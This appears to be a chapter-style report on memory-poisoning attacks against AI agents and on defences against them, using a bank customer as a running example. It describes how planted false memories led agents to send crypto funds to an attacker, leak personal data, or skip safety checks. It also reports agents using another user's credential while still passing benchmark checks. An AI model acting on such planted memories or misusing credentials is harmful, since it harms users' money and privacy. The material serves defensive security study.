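*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Such agents managed over $25 million in total. ElizaOS kept the history of all users and connected apps in one database and regularly fed it back to the model. In a demonstration on a test network, the researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When someone then used X to request a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's account. ElizaOS kept its private keys away from the model, but this did not prevent the attack because the agent ordered the transfer itself.

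The researchers then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, and ran it on four models. On the strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ordinary prompt injection hardly ever succeeded, but false memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases. Telling the agents to ask the user before any financial transaction did not reliably prevent this, especially when the false memory was subtle. The benchmark placed the memories directly in the context, so it measures the effect of a false memory once it is there, but not how often an attacker can plant one.

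Training worked better than instructions. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of false memories, and the success rate of 121 attacks against simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested two web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, on 45 tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Without defences, hostile text on web pages and changes to the agent's stored context each succeeded more than 80% of the time. Labelling web text as data and adding safety instructions greatly reduced the attacks through web pages, but changes to the stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and up to 63% on Browser-use.

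Agent-E keeps no history between sessions, so the researchers changed its plan for the current task instead. The 46% result therefore shows how readily an agent relies on its own notes, and is only indirect evidence about long-term memory.

False notes about an agent's own work can be particularly harmful. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that must validate patient data before importing it. The forged entries state that the validation has already taken place, rather than telling the agent to skip it, so the agent has no reason to repeat it. Across three kinds of agent and three models, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials when there was no defence. At Maria's bank, a similar entry might state that the name on a new payee's account had already passed a check.

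The attacker in that study could already write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin. This is a strong assumption for a bank that controls its own database, but a weaker one for a general-purpose assistant with dozens of plugins.

### A website that wrote to ChatGPT's memory

In October 2025, the browser-security company LayerX reported that a malicious web page could write to ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery. If a logged-in user followed a link to the page, the page sent a request that used her existing login and saved hidden instructions. Those instructions could then influence ChatGPT's answer to her next request. In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked for a program and received one that also fetched code from an outside server. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but it was easy to miss.

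The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered it most dangerous in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas users are logged in to ChatGPT by default and Atlas had stopped only six of 103 malicious pages in LayerX's tests. An ordinary forged request takes effect once, but these instructions stayed in memory until the user deleted them in the settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025). Because memory belongs to the account, instructions saved on a user's home computer also applied on her work computer.

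LayerX sells protection against such attacks, and it withheld the technical details, so outsiders could not easily check its account. It said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer only on prompt injection in general, which he called "a frontier, unresolved security problem". Websites, however, have had good defences against forged requests for years. One such defence, a form token, would have blocked the write but would not have removed anything already saved.

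Karamchandani and colleagues describe an earlier, related attack called SpAIware, which used prompt injection to write to ChatGPT's memory. They say OpenAI took more than two months to patch it. OWASP now lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk in its 2026 top ten for agents. Later research systems have changed what software stores with each memory and what it checks before an agent may rely on one.

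### Keeping users apart

The most direct protection against leaks between users is to give each user a separate memory. The bank's code takes the customer number from the session record, never from the model, and searches only that customer's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study, MemLeak, that traced leaks between users to searches over a shared memory store.

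Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured what agents do with another user's data. They put 763 past logins from all the users of AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, into one store. Searches of this store returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but the agents rarely acted on it.

In a harsher test, the memory lacked the user's own credential and contained another person's, labeled as hers. Seven agents used that credential in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Some of these runs passed the benchmark's official check, so a developer who counted only completed tasks would have missed the problem.

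Adding the owner's name to each credential cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one, but each model also completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was clean. Naming the owner is a useful second layer of protection, but it depends on the model reading the name and acting on it, whereas separate memories keep another customer's entry from reaching the model.

Separation is harder when people want to share what an agent learns. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred crystallography methods in a shared guide. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may reveal unpublished research. As in a group chat, the software can prevent this by including an entry only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to read its source.

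### Sources, expiry dates and signatures

To deal with false and stale claims, the software has to save more than the text. An entry could have the form

*e* = (*owner*, *source*, *date saved*, *expiry*, *text*)

The source label might be "typed by Maria", "payment reference" or "written by the model", and code must set it according to where the text came from. In Karamchandani and colleagues' study, the attacker could label his own entries as verified work by the agent, so a simple check of the source let them through.

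Labels also have to stay attached when the software rewrites a record. If it merges something Maria typed with a payment reference, the result should keep both sources and the earlier of the two expiry dates. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* tests a filter that keeps a recorded permission only if every source the record cites is valid and came from somebody entitled to grant that permission. The filter would reject Northside's supposed approval because its only source is a stranger's payment reference.

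An expiry date limits how long a stale claim lasts, but the agent can still rely on the claim until then. If the note about Maria's daily limit expires after six months, it is wrong from May until September. The bank has the current limit in its records, so the agent should look it up there instead of saving a copy. Expiry is more useful for facts that the bank can't look up, such as the name of Maria's employer.

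The bank can also sign each write with a message authentication code over the whole entry, including its labels. Leong simulated a similar control on 37 models in four multi-turn scenarios by removing unsigned text before the models saw it. The average rate at which they followed planted instructions to delete files fell from 45.2% to 2.5%.

But signing memory does not make tool output safe. Suppose the agent retrieves Maria's payments, and the model turns the stranger's reference into a note that Maria has approved Northside. The bank's software saves and signs the note, and the signature is valid because the software did write the entry. The stranger's text can also influence the agent during the same session, before the software saves it, and checking stored entries does not prevent that.

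Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, tested signed memory against an attacker who controls a component with permission to write. On two GPT models, 99% of the subtler forgeries succeeded, almost the same rate as with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, 44% succeeded with or without signatures.

### Checking a memory against what happened

Karamchandani and colleagues proposed a filter, SENTINEL, that looks for signs of forgery in an entry's wording and structure. It reduced the forgeries' success rate to as low as 0% and rejected none of 326 genuine records. Rahman and Kim rebuilt the main part of the filter and tested it with reworded forgeries, which it almost never stopped. Their rebuilt version also made agents repeat a third of the checks they could legitimately have skipped, because some genuine records read like forgeries.

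Rahman and Kim's own system, PoEM, ignores the wording and checks whether the event took place. When trusted code carries out a safety check, it adds an entry to a log that the model can't write to:

*m*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *a*ᵢ ‖ *x*ᵢ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *a* is the action, *x* is what the action concerned, *s* is the step number and *k* is the secret key. Each code also covers the previous one, as in the hash chains that protect transcripts.

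Suppose the agent's memory contains a claim that Maria's landlord has a new account and that the name on it has passed a check. When the agent proposes to skip the check, the code searches the log for a name check on that exact account, so a check on her sister's account doesn't count. The agent may skip the check only if the code finds a matching entry and the chain of codes is unbroken. Otherwise, the code runs the check. The researchers also tried a simpler version that ignored *x*, and it wrongly accepted a genuine entry about something else.

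The table shows results for the subtler forgeries on GPT-4o. The last column shows how often the agent could skip a check that had really taken place.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, as rebuilt | 99% | 67% |
| Rejecting unusual entries | 85% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the check | 0% | 0% |
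| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Both of PoEM's figures follow from its rule. The method in the row above PoEM may suit a bank better. If a name check takes a second, the bank can repeat it before every payment to a new account and needs no log of past checks. PoEM is more useful when a check is slow or needs a person. With 1,000 entries in the log, PoEM took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time for one model call.

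PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. If a false memory leads the agent to do something else harmful, nothing checks the log. Entries also count forever unless the developer adds an expiry date. Rahman and Kim's entries record that a check ran but have no field for the result, so a bank should add one. Otherwise a failed name check would count the same as a successful one. Even then, the log can't show that the service behind the check gave the right answer.

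It is unclear whether better models will be easier or harder to fool. Rahman and Kim found that the subtler forgeries worked far more often on the GPT models than on the smaller Llama, and concluded that the threat grows with capability. In Patlan and colleagues' cryptocurrency tests, however, more capable models resisted false memories better. The two studies used different attacks. Many of the cryptocurrency memories called for something suspicious, such as buying a different token, which a good model may detect. Rahman and Kim's forgeries only implied that a check had happened, and the small model often failed to infer this. Neither study included any of today's strongest models.

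### Preferences but never permissions

These defences make false memories rarer, but none of them makes memory reliable enough to authorize a payment. Memory may therefore hold preferences, but never permissions. Write *R* for the bank's own records, including the session record and the table of approvals, and *M* for the agent's memory. If *A* is the set of actions the bank will carry out, then

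*A*(*R*, *M*) = *A*(*R*)

for every possible *M*. Memory can influence which of the permitted actions the agent proposes, but it can't add one.

*Authority Before Utility* (2026) points to a long tradition in computer security of basing access on permission, no matter how relevant the information is. A memory search instead ranks entries by how well they match the request. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months ago can override newer evidence just because it matches better.

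Suppose Maria tells her bank's agent, "My assistant may book travel for me", and the software saves the sentence. In November, a program identified as her assistant sends the bank a request to pay $600 for a hotel. The bank will make the payment if it treats the saved sentence as permission.

The sentence doesn't identify which assistant Maria meant, and she could have been referring to a colleague. It also includes no spending limit or end date. Maria may have stopped using the assistant in July, and the sentence might have come from a stranger's text or another customer's chat.

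Under the rule, the bank divides the sentence into parts.

| Part | Where the bank keeps it |
|---|---|
| Maria likes to delegate her travel bookings | The agent's memory |
| Which program is her assistant | The bank's list of programs she has connected |
| It may pay for hotels and trains, up to $600 per booking, until December 31 | The table of approvals, after she confirms it in the bank's app |

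The remembered preference is still useful. When Maria mentions a trip, the agent can offer to set up the permission and fill in most of the form for her. She has to confirm only once for a permission that covers many payments. After that, the payment code reads only the table of approvals, not the memory. If she withdraws the approval, the old sentence may stay in memory and lead the agent to say that her assistant can still book hotels, but the payment would fail.

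The agent can, however, safely obey a remembered restriction such as "never let my assistant book flights", just as the model may end a session early. At worst, Maria has to make a booking herself. But the memory search might not return that entry when the assistant asks for a flight, so if Maria wants the restriction to hold every time, it also has to be in the bank's records.

A saved preference can also do harm when the assistant stays within its permission. If the assistant may spend $600 on a hotel, a planted note that Maria prefers a certain hotel could lead it to pay a dishonest owner. Matters of taste are especially easy to manipulate. In Patlan and colleagues' tests of web agents, a false step in the agent's plan changed the answers to questions of opinion in 94.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for questions of fact. If the assistant chose the hotel based on a saved preference, the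 confirmation screen should therefore show where that preference came from. Maria is more likely to stop the payment if she reads that the assistant saved it from a web page she has never visited.
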